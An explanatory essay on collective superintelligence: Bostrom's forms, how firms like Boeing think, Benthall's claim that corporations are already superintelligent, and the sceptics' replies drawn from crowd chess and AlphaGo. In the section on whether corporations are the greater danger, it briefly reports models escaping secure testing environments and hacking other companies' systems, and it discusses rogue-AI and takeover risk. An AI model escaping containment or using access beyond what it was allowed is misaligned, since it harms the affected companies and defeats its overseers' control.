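# Collective superintelligence: organisations as thinking systems, and what happens when AI joins them

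## What collective superintelligence means and how an organisation thinks

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, together with its tools and procedures, to solve problems. The encyclopedia entry *Collective Intelligence* (Krause, 2026) sets out three conditions that a mere crowd does not meet. Members must gather information at least partly independently, process it through social interaction, and produce a solution that an isolated individual could not have reached. Collective superintelligence is a much stronger term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a system of many smaller intellects that far outperforms any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Some writers apply the term to today's firms and states, and others object. Much of that dispute depends on how an organisation solves problems.

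At the peak of work on the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, about 4,200 Boeing engineers at 13 sites were designing the aircraft, according to Design News (1996). Some 20,000 more people worked on it at 545 supplier companies, and the finished plane had about three million parts. Alan Mulally, who ran the programme, held design meetings that could last five hours, but the engines came from specialist manufacturers and the avionics from Honeywell, and nobody could have held the whole design in mind. Some 24,000 people each did a little of the thinking, but their work also had to fit together. IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995) reports that when workers joined the wing and centre fuselage of the first 777, the left wing tip was only 0.03 millimetres out of position. That fit came from thousands of separate decisions by many people, which a shared computer model and a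 set of procedures kept consistent.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains. He distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a software emulation of a human brain, which at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", so it can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom illustrates this with chimpanzees, which lack complex language and could not fully make up for that with more time or greater numbers. Collective superintelligence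 combines many smaller intellects into a whole that must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Bostrom finds this form less clear-cut than speed superintelligence but more familiar, since people have long experience of firms, work teams, academic communities and countries.

Bostrom says a collective can improve by gaining members, by gaining better members, or by organising them better. To show what numbers alone might do, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one scientist of Newton's calibre appears for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts its civilisation as a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. Smaller gains, such as a 50 per cent rise in world population or a better format for academic conferences, would fall well short.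 He also suggests that, with enough integration, the collective might become a single mind and then a quality superintelligence.

Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, the problems it can solve as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could solve after building something more capable. All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach too, if it can eventually build any form of superintelligence.

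The three forms of superintelligence are harder to rank by direct reach. Speed helps most with serial tasks, in which each step must wait for the one before. A collective does best on parallel tasks, which many workers can take on at once, and on tasks that call for many different skills. Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence would be the most capable form, in a sense he admits is vague, because some problems have so many interlocking parts that nobody can solve and check them piece by piece. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could write a novel as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

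*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, goes further and suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. The collective needs a task that can be divided, has more communication overhead, and takes longer to finish any single piece of work. Diversity is the obvious counterexample, since people in a group know different things and approach problems differently. But according to the guide, one fast system could take varied approaches at different times. That is reasonable for an imagined mind with every relevant skill, but no person has them all, so people who want a wide range of expertise have had to form groups.

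### Where the bar stands

Bostrom measures collective superintelligence against the systems of the early twenty-first century. No firm of that period can qualify, because it would have to vastly outperform every system of its time, including itself. He accepts that the result depends on the date used as the baseline. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and language, writing and printing have raised collective intelligence a great deal further, so humanity today could be considered nearly superintelligent by a Pleistocene standard.

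His general definition, however, compares an intellect with the best individual human minds, while his definition for collectives compares it with every existing system, including groups. Boeing is far better than any individual at designing aircraft, though one domain is not "many very general domains". Under the collective definition, Boeing is one of the existing systems that a superintelligence would have to outperform. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Boeing and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. Those who say that firms are already superintelligent tend to be comparing them with a single human being.

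Bostrom's usage has shifted too. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. This excluded companies and the scientific community, because they were not intellects and did many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he had broadened the term to include systems of many intellects and no longer required wisdom. An organisation that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology could therefore count as superintelligent even if it failed to guard against its own destruction.

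VentureBeat's *The promise of collective superintelligence* uses the term more loosely, for a research programme that its author has pursued for a decade and recommends as a safer path to superintelligence. *Are corporations superintelligent* keeps to Bostrom's sense, which covers only hypothetical systems, and describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence. The narrower usage is preferable, if only because it reserves the term for systems far more capable than a company like Boeing.

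### How an organisation processes information

The simplest thing a group can do is more of the work one person already does. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. Specialisation also lets a group do more kinds of work. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any of its doctors, because each doctor learned one part of medicine thoroughly and left the rest to colleagues. Boeing similarly divided the work on the 777 among 238 design-build teams, each responsible for a part of the airframe or one of the aircraft's systems. The teams included people from manufacturing, procurement and customer support as well as engineers.

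Groups also catch mistakes. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. No group solved the last two problems, but most of the suggestions the groups rejected on those problems were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them.

All this exchange takes up attention, which is scarce, and hierarchy is one way to save it. Suppose that 1,000 workers report to 100 supervisors, the supervisors to ten managers and the managers to one director. Nobody has to listen to more than ten people, and the director receives ten summaries instead of a thousand reports. But a message that goes from a worker up to the director and down to a worker in another branch is passed on six times. If each person passes on nine-tenths of what matters, only about 53 per cent arrives.

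Written records partly solve this problem. A drawing or a ledger lets one person use another's result without meeting them, and it remains after its author leaves. On the 777, the main record was a three-dimensional digital model, which engineers worked on through more than 2,200 networked workstations. A designer could assemble parts on screen and see whether any of them occupied the same space. On earlier projects, engineers had relied on expensive physical mock-ups to find such clashes.

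Procedures are also a kind of record. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. The employee who steps in is no quicker than anyone else would be. Any part the company's intelligence played came months or years earlier, when managers worked out the rules and incentives that put an employee there, ready to act. Organisations often look slow because they do much of their thinking in advance.

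The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied such a process while working as a civilian scientist on US Navy ships. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how navigation teams on the bridge establish the ship's position every few minutes when they are near land. Sailors on either side of the bridge sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off the compass bearings. They report them by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. A plotter then draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. The plotter estimates where the ship will be next, the team chooses new landmarks, and the cycle starts again.

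Hutchins calls this computation, literally. Information about the ship's position starts as an angle in an eyepiece and becomes a spoken number, a written entry and then a pencil line, with somebody doing a small, fairly easy operation at each stage. The people who made the chart and the instruments did a good part of the work long before the voyage. He concludes that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from their members alone, and that these depend on how the group is organised. The evidence for this is good where the task is well defined and the procedure old, as in navigation. The further claim that the team is itself an agent with its own aims is contested.

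Hutchins also ran computer simulations in which small neural networks communicated while each interpreted the same situation. More communication did not always improve the outcome. Networks in close contact from the start tended to settle quickly on the same interpretation, whether or not the evidence supported it. Krause's condition that members gather information independently guards against this failure.

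### Why more people do not always help

Part of almost any job is serial. Take one that would occupy a single worker for 100 hours, of which 90 can be split among any number of people and ten cannot. A thousand workers get through the 90 hours in just over five minutes, and then the serial part takes ten hours regardless. The whole job takes 10.09 hours, so the thousand are about 9.9 times faster than one. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about processors in 1967. If *p* is the share of the work that can be split and *n* the number of workers, then

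speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

With *p* at 0.9, ten workers are 5.3 times faster than one, and a hundred are 9.2 times faster, but no number of workers can be ten times faster. Speed superintelligence differs in practice because one worker who thought and acted a thousand times faster would finish everything in six minutes.

An organisation gains more by shrinking the serial part. If only one per cent of the job can't be split, the same thousand workers finish it 91 times faster than one worker would. Boeing tried something similar with the 777. On earlier jetliners, one team designed the structure of a section and then handed it to the systems engineers, who often found late in the process that their equipment did not fit. On the 777, the teams worked at the same time and used the shared model to keep their designs consistent. IEEE Spectrum reports that this cut change errors and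 rework by 65 per cent. A Boeing manager was more cautious, telling Design News that many sections had met a goal of a 50 per cent cut compared with the 767.

Amdahl's law overstates what large groups can achieve, because it assumes that work can be divided without loss. In practice, groups face coordination overhead, which is the time, information and effort lost in getting several workers to act as one. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people have 45 pairwise links and a hundred have 4,950, so ten times the staff means 110 times the possible conversations. Boeing's 4,200 engineers alone formed some 8.8 million pairs. No firm keeps all these links open. Teams, hierarchies and shared records exist largely to make most of them unnecessary, but a firm may still lack a link that it turns out to need.

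Airbus had this experience with its A380. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall*, engineers in Hamburg used older versions of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse, and wiring from Hamburg did not fit the aircraft on the Toulouse assembly line. By March 2007, according to CNNMoney's *Big plane, big problems* (2007), another 20 assembled planes still had to fly to Hamburg, where workers would tear out the wiring and replace it by hand. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* puts the parent company EADS's lost profits from the backlog at about 5 billion euros. Software was probably only part of the cause, as a former Airbus chief executive also blamed the incomplete integration of a company spread over four countries.

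Science has a similar difficulty, even without central management. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed limited attention, since researchers can read only so many papers and most new work goes unnoticed. A physicist who had worked on graphene replied that the easy experiments were gone, and that each of his own had been harder than the last. We can't tell which of them is right by counting famous discoveries. But if limited attention is even part of the cause, MegaEarth would gain less from its 700,000 Newtons than we might expect, because other researchers could miss their papers.

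In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one firm does not employ everyone, if directing people inside a firm is cheaper than bargaining with them in a market. He answered that both methods have costs. Buying from outsiders means finding prices and negotiating contracts, while running things internally becomes harder as the firm grows and its managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Later models of firm size, including some that add AI, build on this balance. The balance also explains why cheaper communication need not produce larger firms. For example, Boeing laid its own data cable across the Pacific to share design files with the Japanese companies that handled about a fifth of the 777's design and manufacture, and the cable made it easier to leave that work outside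 Boeing.

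## The view that firms and states are already superintelligent

Some writers argue that firms, states, markets and religions are already superintelligent, since they do what no individual could, and that people have lived among them for centuries. Sebastian Benthall, later a researcher at Berkeley's School of Information, made a careful case for this in 2012. He was responding to the common worry that an AI much more capable than people would have reason to make itself more capable still, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals were unlike ours. Benthall accepted this reasoning but thought it already applied to some existing organisations.

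### Benthall's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation is a group of coordinated people together with the information technology they use.
2. Many organisations pursue their goals far better than any individual member could.
3. These organisations work to improve their own thinking, for example by buying computers, hiring analysts and paying for AI research.
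4. Some of them probably have goals quite unlike those of human beings.
5. Worries about self-improving machines therefore apply to organisations already.

The argument depends heavily on the first premise, because an organisation made up only of people could think no faster than they can read and talk. Benthall's example was CVS, the American pharmacy chain, which records what customers buy when they swipe a loyalty card and searches the data for patterns that help it stock shelves and set prices. No individual could do this, and computers do much of the work.

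To support the third premise, he described a software company that writes its own issue tracker, the program in which developers record bugs and plan changes. A better tracker helps them improve everything else they write, including the tracker. One critic replied that such gains soon fade. If each improvement leads, on average, to another 0.9 times as large, the total never exceeds ten times the first improvement, whereas at a ratio of 1.1 it grows without limit. The critic thought the ratio was far below 1 for companies and above 1 for a dangerous AI, but had no measurements of either.

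Benthall's later work questions whether a machine would get above 1 either. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), he takes up Bostrom's proposal that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement. Let *I* be the system's intelligence. If the system contributes effort in proportion to *I*, outsiders contribute a fixed amount *b*, and resistance stays constant at *k*, then

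d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / *k*

and growth is exponential. But resistance may rise as the system uses up the easy improvements. If it rises in proportion to *I*, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*)

and the rate of growth settles towards the constant *a*/*c*. Intelligence keeps rising, but there is no explosion.

Benthall then considers how a system could get better at prediction. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence. The remaining option is better data, which has no fixed limit but has to come from the outside world. A retailer with a loyalty card scheme collects such data every day, so an established organisation may be better placed to improve its thinking than a program rewriting itself in isolation. Benthall admits that this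 does not rule out an intelligence explosion. The companies that build AI systems also buy hardware and gather data for them, so these systems do not develop in isolation either.

### Whether an organisation has goals of its own

Benthall's premises assume that an organisation can have goals. Another critic objected that only leaders have goals, and that these often conflict with their followers' goals. Benthall called this the objection he found most threatening. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers had already offered an answer in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and documents, and most of it in its members' minds and skills. It reasons partly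 through set procedures. When an employee proposes something new, other members check the proposal against the corporation's goals before anyone acts on it.

Kuipers's main example is Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he argues could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. The episode could be described as politics among senior managers, and Kuipers thinks such politics is how a corporation makes a decision, much as competing signals between neurons settle which one fires. The example shows that Apple was not Jobs, but Apple could still have been simply whichever managers won. Kuipers's better evidence is that internal checks usually stop even a chief executive or a director of a large company from changing its priorities very much.

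The law also treats corporations as agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the corporation as the standard example of a collective, non-human legal agent, which owns property and makes contracts in its own name. But a shell company with no staff can do both, so legal agency is poor evidence of intelligence. Kuipers limits his claim to large, lasting corporate entities, including governments, churches and unions.

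Kuipers's account also bears on whether organisations' goals differ from ours. For-profit corporations typically aim to increase shareholder value, and competition favours those that accumulate and protect wealth. They have no natural lifespan and, in Kuipers's view, no conscience, because they cannot feel shame or guilt. Their goals can change, although American courts have held directors to the interests of shareholders, most famously in a 1919 case against Ford. Kuipers finds that boards may still consider employees, the community and the environment if they can justify doing so by shareholders' long-term interests. He never calls corporations superintelligent, and he thinks they lack imagination.

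### Corporations, democracies and religions

In a November 2025 talk, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said, "Superintelligence is already all around us: corporations, democracies, religions, cultures". The Harvard Gazette reported the talk in December in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. His reason was that all of these have capabilities that humans lack on their own. His example was *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement in factories. Nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers have to judge which information about the wider process matters most to each worker. Workers who got the right information were better able to improve their own step.

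Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give an older example, a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain. The scribe did not understand what the accounting system did for the wider economy, and they conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They see language, writing, law and bureaucracy as earlier intelligence explosions, each of which created a new social unit of thought without changing individual brains.

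These examples show that organisations can do things their members cannot do alone, but the same is true of two people carrying a piano. Even if we count only intellectual work, the examples show no more than collective intelligence in the ordinary sense. Weyl also has an unusual idea of intelligence, which depends less on whether a system completes a task as a human would than on whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information according to an internal logic. A religion could meet that standard without being good at solving problems in many domains, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

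### Muehlhauser's objection

Benthall had asked Luke Muehlhauser whether Google was a superhuman intelligence. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, said that it depended on the definition. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of environments and constraints. This ability allowed humans to farm, build cities and reach the moon, although many animals are faster or stronger.

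A superhuman intelligence would therefore have to match or beat people at just about everything they do, including social manipulation and composing music. An organisation might be much better than the median person at digging oil wells, but Muehlhauser thought it would be strange for it also to be better at writing novels, proving theorems and playing the stock market. He added that the brains of an organisation's members have to fit inside their skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

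Benthall replied that organisations have warehouses of computers too. On breadth, he thought only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, so an oil company's inability to compose music doesn't make it less intelligent. That makes the test too easy. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had every skill its goal required, but few people would call it generally intelligent. One of Benthall's critics made this point and added that Deep Blue could learn only chess, while humans can learn the flute even though their distant ancestors never saw one. Benthall answered that an organisation in need of a good flute player would hire one.

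In one sense, an organisation gains a skill when it hires someone who has it. An organisation that hires a flautist can now play the flute, and it may have gained that ability in weeks, when a person would have needed years of practice. If general intelligence is the ability to gain new skills as they become useful, a rich firm has a good deal of it.

A firm can only hire skills that somebody already has. It can pay for research into things nobody understands, and its researchers may succeed, but they are still limited to human abilities. Hiring also doesn't bring every skill together in one mind. Someone who knows both chemistry and law can see a connection between them unaided, but a chemist and a lawyer at the same firm have to talk to find it, and one of them has to realise that there is something to talk about. A firm can also lose a skill when the person who has it leaves. Kuipers describes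 Jobs's ability to envision products as one of his great gifts at Apple, and Apple lost that ability when it dismissed him.

Benthall also gave organisations credit for AI research that they outsource. But if purchased skills count, any firm with enough money has almost every human skill, and so does any billionaire, and we are then describing the abilities of the whole economy. His reply answers much of Muehlhauser's objection about breadth, because a wealthy organisation can acquire most human skills given time. It does not show that the organisation is better at any one of them than the best person it can find. For that, the organisation has to divide the work well, and *Are corporations superintelligent* credits corporations with superhuman ability only on tasks that split into human-sized pieces.

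### Whether AI is more of the same

Some people who hold this view infer that AI continues something societies have managed for a long time, while others infer that corporations are a more pressing danger than AI. Benthall's four premises do not establish either conclusion. All four could be true, and somebody could still build a machine that improves itself a thousand times faster than any firm and needs no staff. Our experience of managing firms might then be of little use, and the machine could easily be the greater danger.

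The premises can also support a third conclusion, that artificial general intelligence is likely. In a 2007 talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a sociologist described organisations as greater-than-human intelligences with memory and intent, and gave this as one of his reasons for thinking it likely.

Weyl is the clearest advocate of continuity. He presents artificial superintelligence as another way of mapping and extending human relationships. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable. His talk abstract on the Berkman Klein Center's page *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025) proposes designing social and technical systems together as a way out of the fear of domination by AI. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing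 Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) similarly describes AI as the latest in a long line of systems for automating, quantifying and structuring social activity. Finn finds the same claim in a new book by the historian Jill Lepore.

This view is reassuring only if societies have managed organisations reasonably well and the same methods would work on AI. Kuipers casts doubt on the first condition, saying that large companies negotiate with most states from an equal or stronger position and lobby to change the laws meant to restrain them. The methods may also fail on AI, because many of them work through people. Kuipers hopes that corporations can learn to draw on the moral sense of their human members, but that would not help with a case he imagines, a financial corporation with no human workers or shareholders.

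Evans and colleagues also expect continuity, but they do not assume that existing controls will be enough. Because AI agents can copy themselves, give the copies different tasks and combine the results, Evans and colleagues want new institutions in which AI systems and people fill fixed roles, as judges and juries do in a courtroom, and some AI systems audit others. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run, so that the actions of a changing collection of models and copies could always be traced to a particular owner. Corporate law is clearly a useful model, but the A-corp would be unnecessary if ordinary company law already solved the problem. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, concludes that the reasons for granting legal personality to non-humans, such as accountability and moral worth, do not yet justify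 granting it to AI.

### Whether corporations are the more pressing danger

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AIs". In a keynote talk reported by Boing Boing (2017), he argued that they show what happens when people build machines to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration. On this account, technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears of the businesses they nominally run. That might explain their fear, but the fear could still be justified.

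To rank the two dangers, we need to know how likely, how severe and how reversible each is. Kuipers calls the risk of a robot takeover "very small", but his evidence is about corporations. Benthall's 2017 paper does supply an argument for a low risk, since a machine that cannot improve itself explosively is less likely to overpower everyone else. One reply to his 2012 case accepted that hostile organisations had killed tens of millions of people, but pointed out that many people and other organisations resist them, whereas an AI catastrophe might be sudden and permanent. An organisation made of people also has some reason to keep people alive.

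The demand to worry about corporations instead of AI resembles what *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. The demand assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other, which is doubtful here because corporations build and direct most advanced AI. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) describes chatbots and corporations as equally indifferent to morality, and warns of a future in which the corporations steer the chatbots. Benthall himself remarked in 2012 that a dominant organisation would be the perfect vehicle for a rogue AI, since it would already have gathered the resources in one place.

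States complicate the ranking further. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that superintelligent machines would be much more hazardous under government control than under corporate control, because governments make their own laws. Recent incidents are also hard to attribute to either the models or the companies alone. Finn mentions models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that escaped their secure testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Preventing a repeat means changing both how the models behave and how the companies test them.

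## The view that organisations fall short of superintelligence

Sceptics accept most of what Benthall and Weyl say organisations can do, but argue that a superintelligence would have a whole set of unusual properties and that a corporation has only some of them. They consider these properties one at a time, and usually exclude the AI that corporations use because it would confuse the comparison.

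### What corporations have and lack

On this view, corporations have general intelligence because their members do. A corporation can plan across many fields, understand its own position in the world, and predict and deceive people. It also far outperforms any individual on work that many people can share, as Boeing did with the 777.

A corporation is at best about as good as its best member at work that cannot be divided among people. Suppose a company the size of Microsoft had to play the board game Go in 2010, years before any program could beat a professional on equal terms. It could pick its strongest player, but thousands of colleagues would add little, and the world champion would still win. Sceptics think big strategic decisions are more like Go than like aircraft design. When a company outwits its competitors, it is usually because a few unusually able people are in charge.

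Size does not make a company think faster either. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time one piece of work takes. A lorry full of hard drives delivers a huge amount of data, but the first file takes hours to arrive. Corporations similarly get a lot of work done but are slow to finish any one piece. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone ten times as fast would do it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people would be only a little quicker than one.

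Organisations respond quickly only when they have prepared in advance, as Target has for shoplifting, which is predictable. A company facing something new has to hold meetings about it, and this slowness is one reason governments can usually keep companies under control, even though governments are also slow.

Corporations also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A comment on AI Impacts' survey of group performance calls an agent "instrumentally efficient" if people cannot find a better way to reach its goals than the one it has chosen. A strong chess program comes close to this for most players, who should assume that its odd moves are good ones. No corporation meets this standard. A company's share price often jumps when the board dismisses a chief executive, because investors had known for years that the company was on the wrong course. The mistake lasted because they could not profit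 from correcting it, whereas an investor who knows that a share is underpriced can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. Companies could use internal betting markets to improve their forecasts, but few do, perhaps because the results would embarrass managers.

The comment concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. A reply objects that efficiency is relative, so an institution can be efficient compared with one rival and not with another. Efficiency is also a severe standard. By the comment's own account, even chess programs that beat every human make some real mistakes, and a machine could be far better than us at everything without being efficient. But the sceptics need only the weaker claim that a company's strategy is often worse than one its own employees could suggest, which few people who have worked for a large company would dispute.

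Sceptics disagree with Benthall most about self-improvement. A company can buy computers and reorganise its departments, but human brains do most of its thinking, and it cannot redesign those. The software company that improved its own issue tracker, for example, gave its programmers better tools but did not change their brains. Attempts to make employees think better often just produce more bureaucracy.

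A corporation's human members restrain it as well. They want different things, and an executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution. Tobacco companies have done great harm, but their employees would presumably refuse to help kill everyone, including themselves. Corporations also operate alongside governments and competitors of similar size, all made up of people who think at the same speed.

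### Kasparov versus the World

The best-known test of whether a crowd can out-think an exceptional individual is a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played against a team that anyone could join over the internet. Microsoft, which hosted the game, counted more than 50,000 voters over the course of the game. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put the usual turnout for a vote at about 5,000.

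The two sides moved on alternate days. After each of Kasparov's moves, four players aged 14 to 19, recruited by Microsoft, published their recommendations. The public then had 18 hours to vote, and the World Team played the move with the most votes. According to Marko and Haworth, 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the recommendations. The rest gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts.

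Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. These votes did little harm. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so careless votes spread across many of them while informed votes concentrate on two or three.

The World Team relied most on Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. Bean, writing on the technology site Slashdot in October 1999, said that she had put in far more work than the other three official analysts. She read the bulletin board, corresponded with stronger players and kept a public analysis tree, which showed the promising moves, the replies to them and the arguments for each, so anyone could see which ideas others had already refuted. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and Kasparov later called it an important contribution to chess. The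 World Team then followed her recommendation on every move up to the 50th, including move 18, when the other three analysts all preferred something else.

On move 51 the voters rejected Krush's recommendation, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. When Microsoft said this was impossible, a team member showed that he alone could supply 5 per cent of the vote. But later computer analysis found that the position was still a theoretical draw after that move. The World Team lost the draw on move 54 with a pawn sacrifice that Krush and others on the bulletin board had recommended. Another official analyst, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a queen move that would have kept the draw.

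On move 58, Krush's recommendation arrived late because of an email failure, and the voters chose a move that members of the bulletin board already knew would lose quickly. Frustrated members then voted to give away their queen, but Microsoft threw out those votes. After his 62nd move, Kasparov announced a forced checkmate that a computer had found, and 51 per cent voted to resign.

Sceptics cite the game because one man beat the rest of the world. Nielsen instead concludes that the World Team became stronger than any of its members. *Collective intelligence in teams* would call this "strong synergy", where a team does better than its best member, as opposed to "weak synergy", where it only does better than its average member.

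The result alone is weak evidence for either side. Kasparov had two human advisers and chess programs, and he read the World Team's bulletin board during the game, so this was hardly one mind against a crowd. A chess player commenting on Nielsen's essay gave most of the credit for the World Team's play to Krush and Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who sent her ideas. He put Krush only 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov and Khalifman about 150 below. A day per move also narrows such gaps, because weaker players can look up openings and try out moves on a real board. The commenter would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters working together against Kasparov.

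If he is right, the game is good evidence that a few strong players can pool their analysis and play above their individual level, but it does little to show that the other 50,000 people contributed much. We also can't blame the voters for the defeat, because the losing move came from the team's most serious analysts.

### A limit of groups or of voting?

Voting alone does not explain how well such teams play. In 1996 the former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an online crowd that also chose its moves by majority vote. The 1999 team prepared for its votes differently, using official recommendations, a bulletin board and, above all, Krush's tree.

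A larger crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, in a game that lasted 32 moves and six weeks. They played a form of chess that shuffles the starting position, so memorised openings were of little use. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that they cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, with five coaches advising them. On move five, 35 per cent voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and a better one won by only 700 votes. Later the team began to look out for disastrous moves in advance, and Carlsen said it never gave him another chance.

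*Crowd IQ* (2024) combined individual answers to an intelligence test by majority vote. The crowd's score rose quickly with its size but levelled off at about 115, well above the average person's score, with 14 people. Where members differed widely in ability, the cleverest of them beat the crowd. Majority voting gives that person one vote, like everyone else. A crowd of people with nearly equal scores could do better than its best member.

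The Go example also applies to a company that lets its best players talk to each other instead of voting. Something like this happened in May 2017, when five world champions played as a team against AlphaGo, the program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, and could discuss every move. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* reports that they lost after 254 moves and never created a real chance. One of them, Chen Yaoye, told Google (2017) that the format took a lot of coordination because Go is usually an individual game.

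Five of the best human players could not match AlphaGo, even by discussing their moves. But AlphaGo was so strong that the result doesn't show how much stronger they were together than apart. They also had no practice as a team, and only hours to play, while Krush and her correspondents had months. The safest reading is that voting loses much of what a group knows, that better coordination recovers some of it, and that none of these human teams played far above the best individuals.

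However, a company did achieve superhuman Go by 2016, which is awkward for the sceptics. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which that year beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In Bostrom's terms, superhuman Go was within the company's indirect reach but not its direct reach. This supports Benthall's decision to count an organisation's machines as part of it, although AlphaGo, once built, needed no organisation to choose its moves.

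### Choosing among ideas

A simple model shows why adding people helps less and less on tasks that need one good idea. Suppose that the quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If *n* people each suggest an idea independently, and someone always picks the best, then

average quality of the chosen idea = 100 + 20 × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Ten people reach 131, a hundred reach 150 and a thousand reach 165. The first nine extra people add 31 points, and the last 900 add only 15.

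Even this is optimistic. People with similar training tend to have similar ideas. If half of the variance in quality is common to everyone, the thousand reach only 146. The group also has to recognise the best idea. Let *r* be the correlation between a judge's ratings and the true quality of the ideas, which are again independent. The formula then becomes

average quality of the chosen idea = 100 + 20 × *r* × *m*(*n*)

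When *r* is 0.5, the idea chosen from a thousand people has a quality of 132, about the same as a perfect judge would get from ten people. A company whose leaders have mediocre judgement therefore gains little from its thousands of clever employees.

For many tasks, judging a solution is easier than inventing one, but it can still be difficult or expensive. An engineer needs much the same skills to find the fault in a rocket's blueprints as to design the rocket, although anyone can tell the design was bad after the rocket explodes. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the most important moves of the game. A team of human experts would probably have rejected the move if somebody had suggested it.

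AISafety.info makes a related claim that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. This can't be tested, but under the model it is plausible if the theory had to come as a single exceptional idea. It is less plausible if the physicists could have reached the theory by taking smaller steps, each building on the last, as Krush's analysts did.

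### Which limits come from human members

Slow thinking is the clearest case, since a company of AI agents would not be limited to human speed or need sleep. Krush sent her recommendation on move 58 late, after she could no longer stay up. But the gain would be smaller if everyone still had to wait for one person's approval. Customers, factories and laboratory experiments would also be as slow as before.

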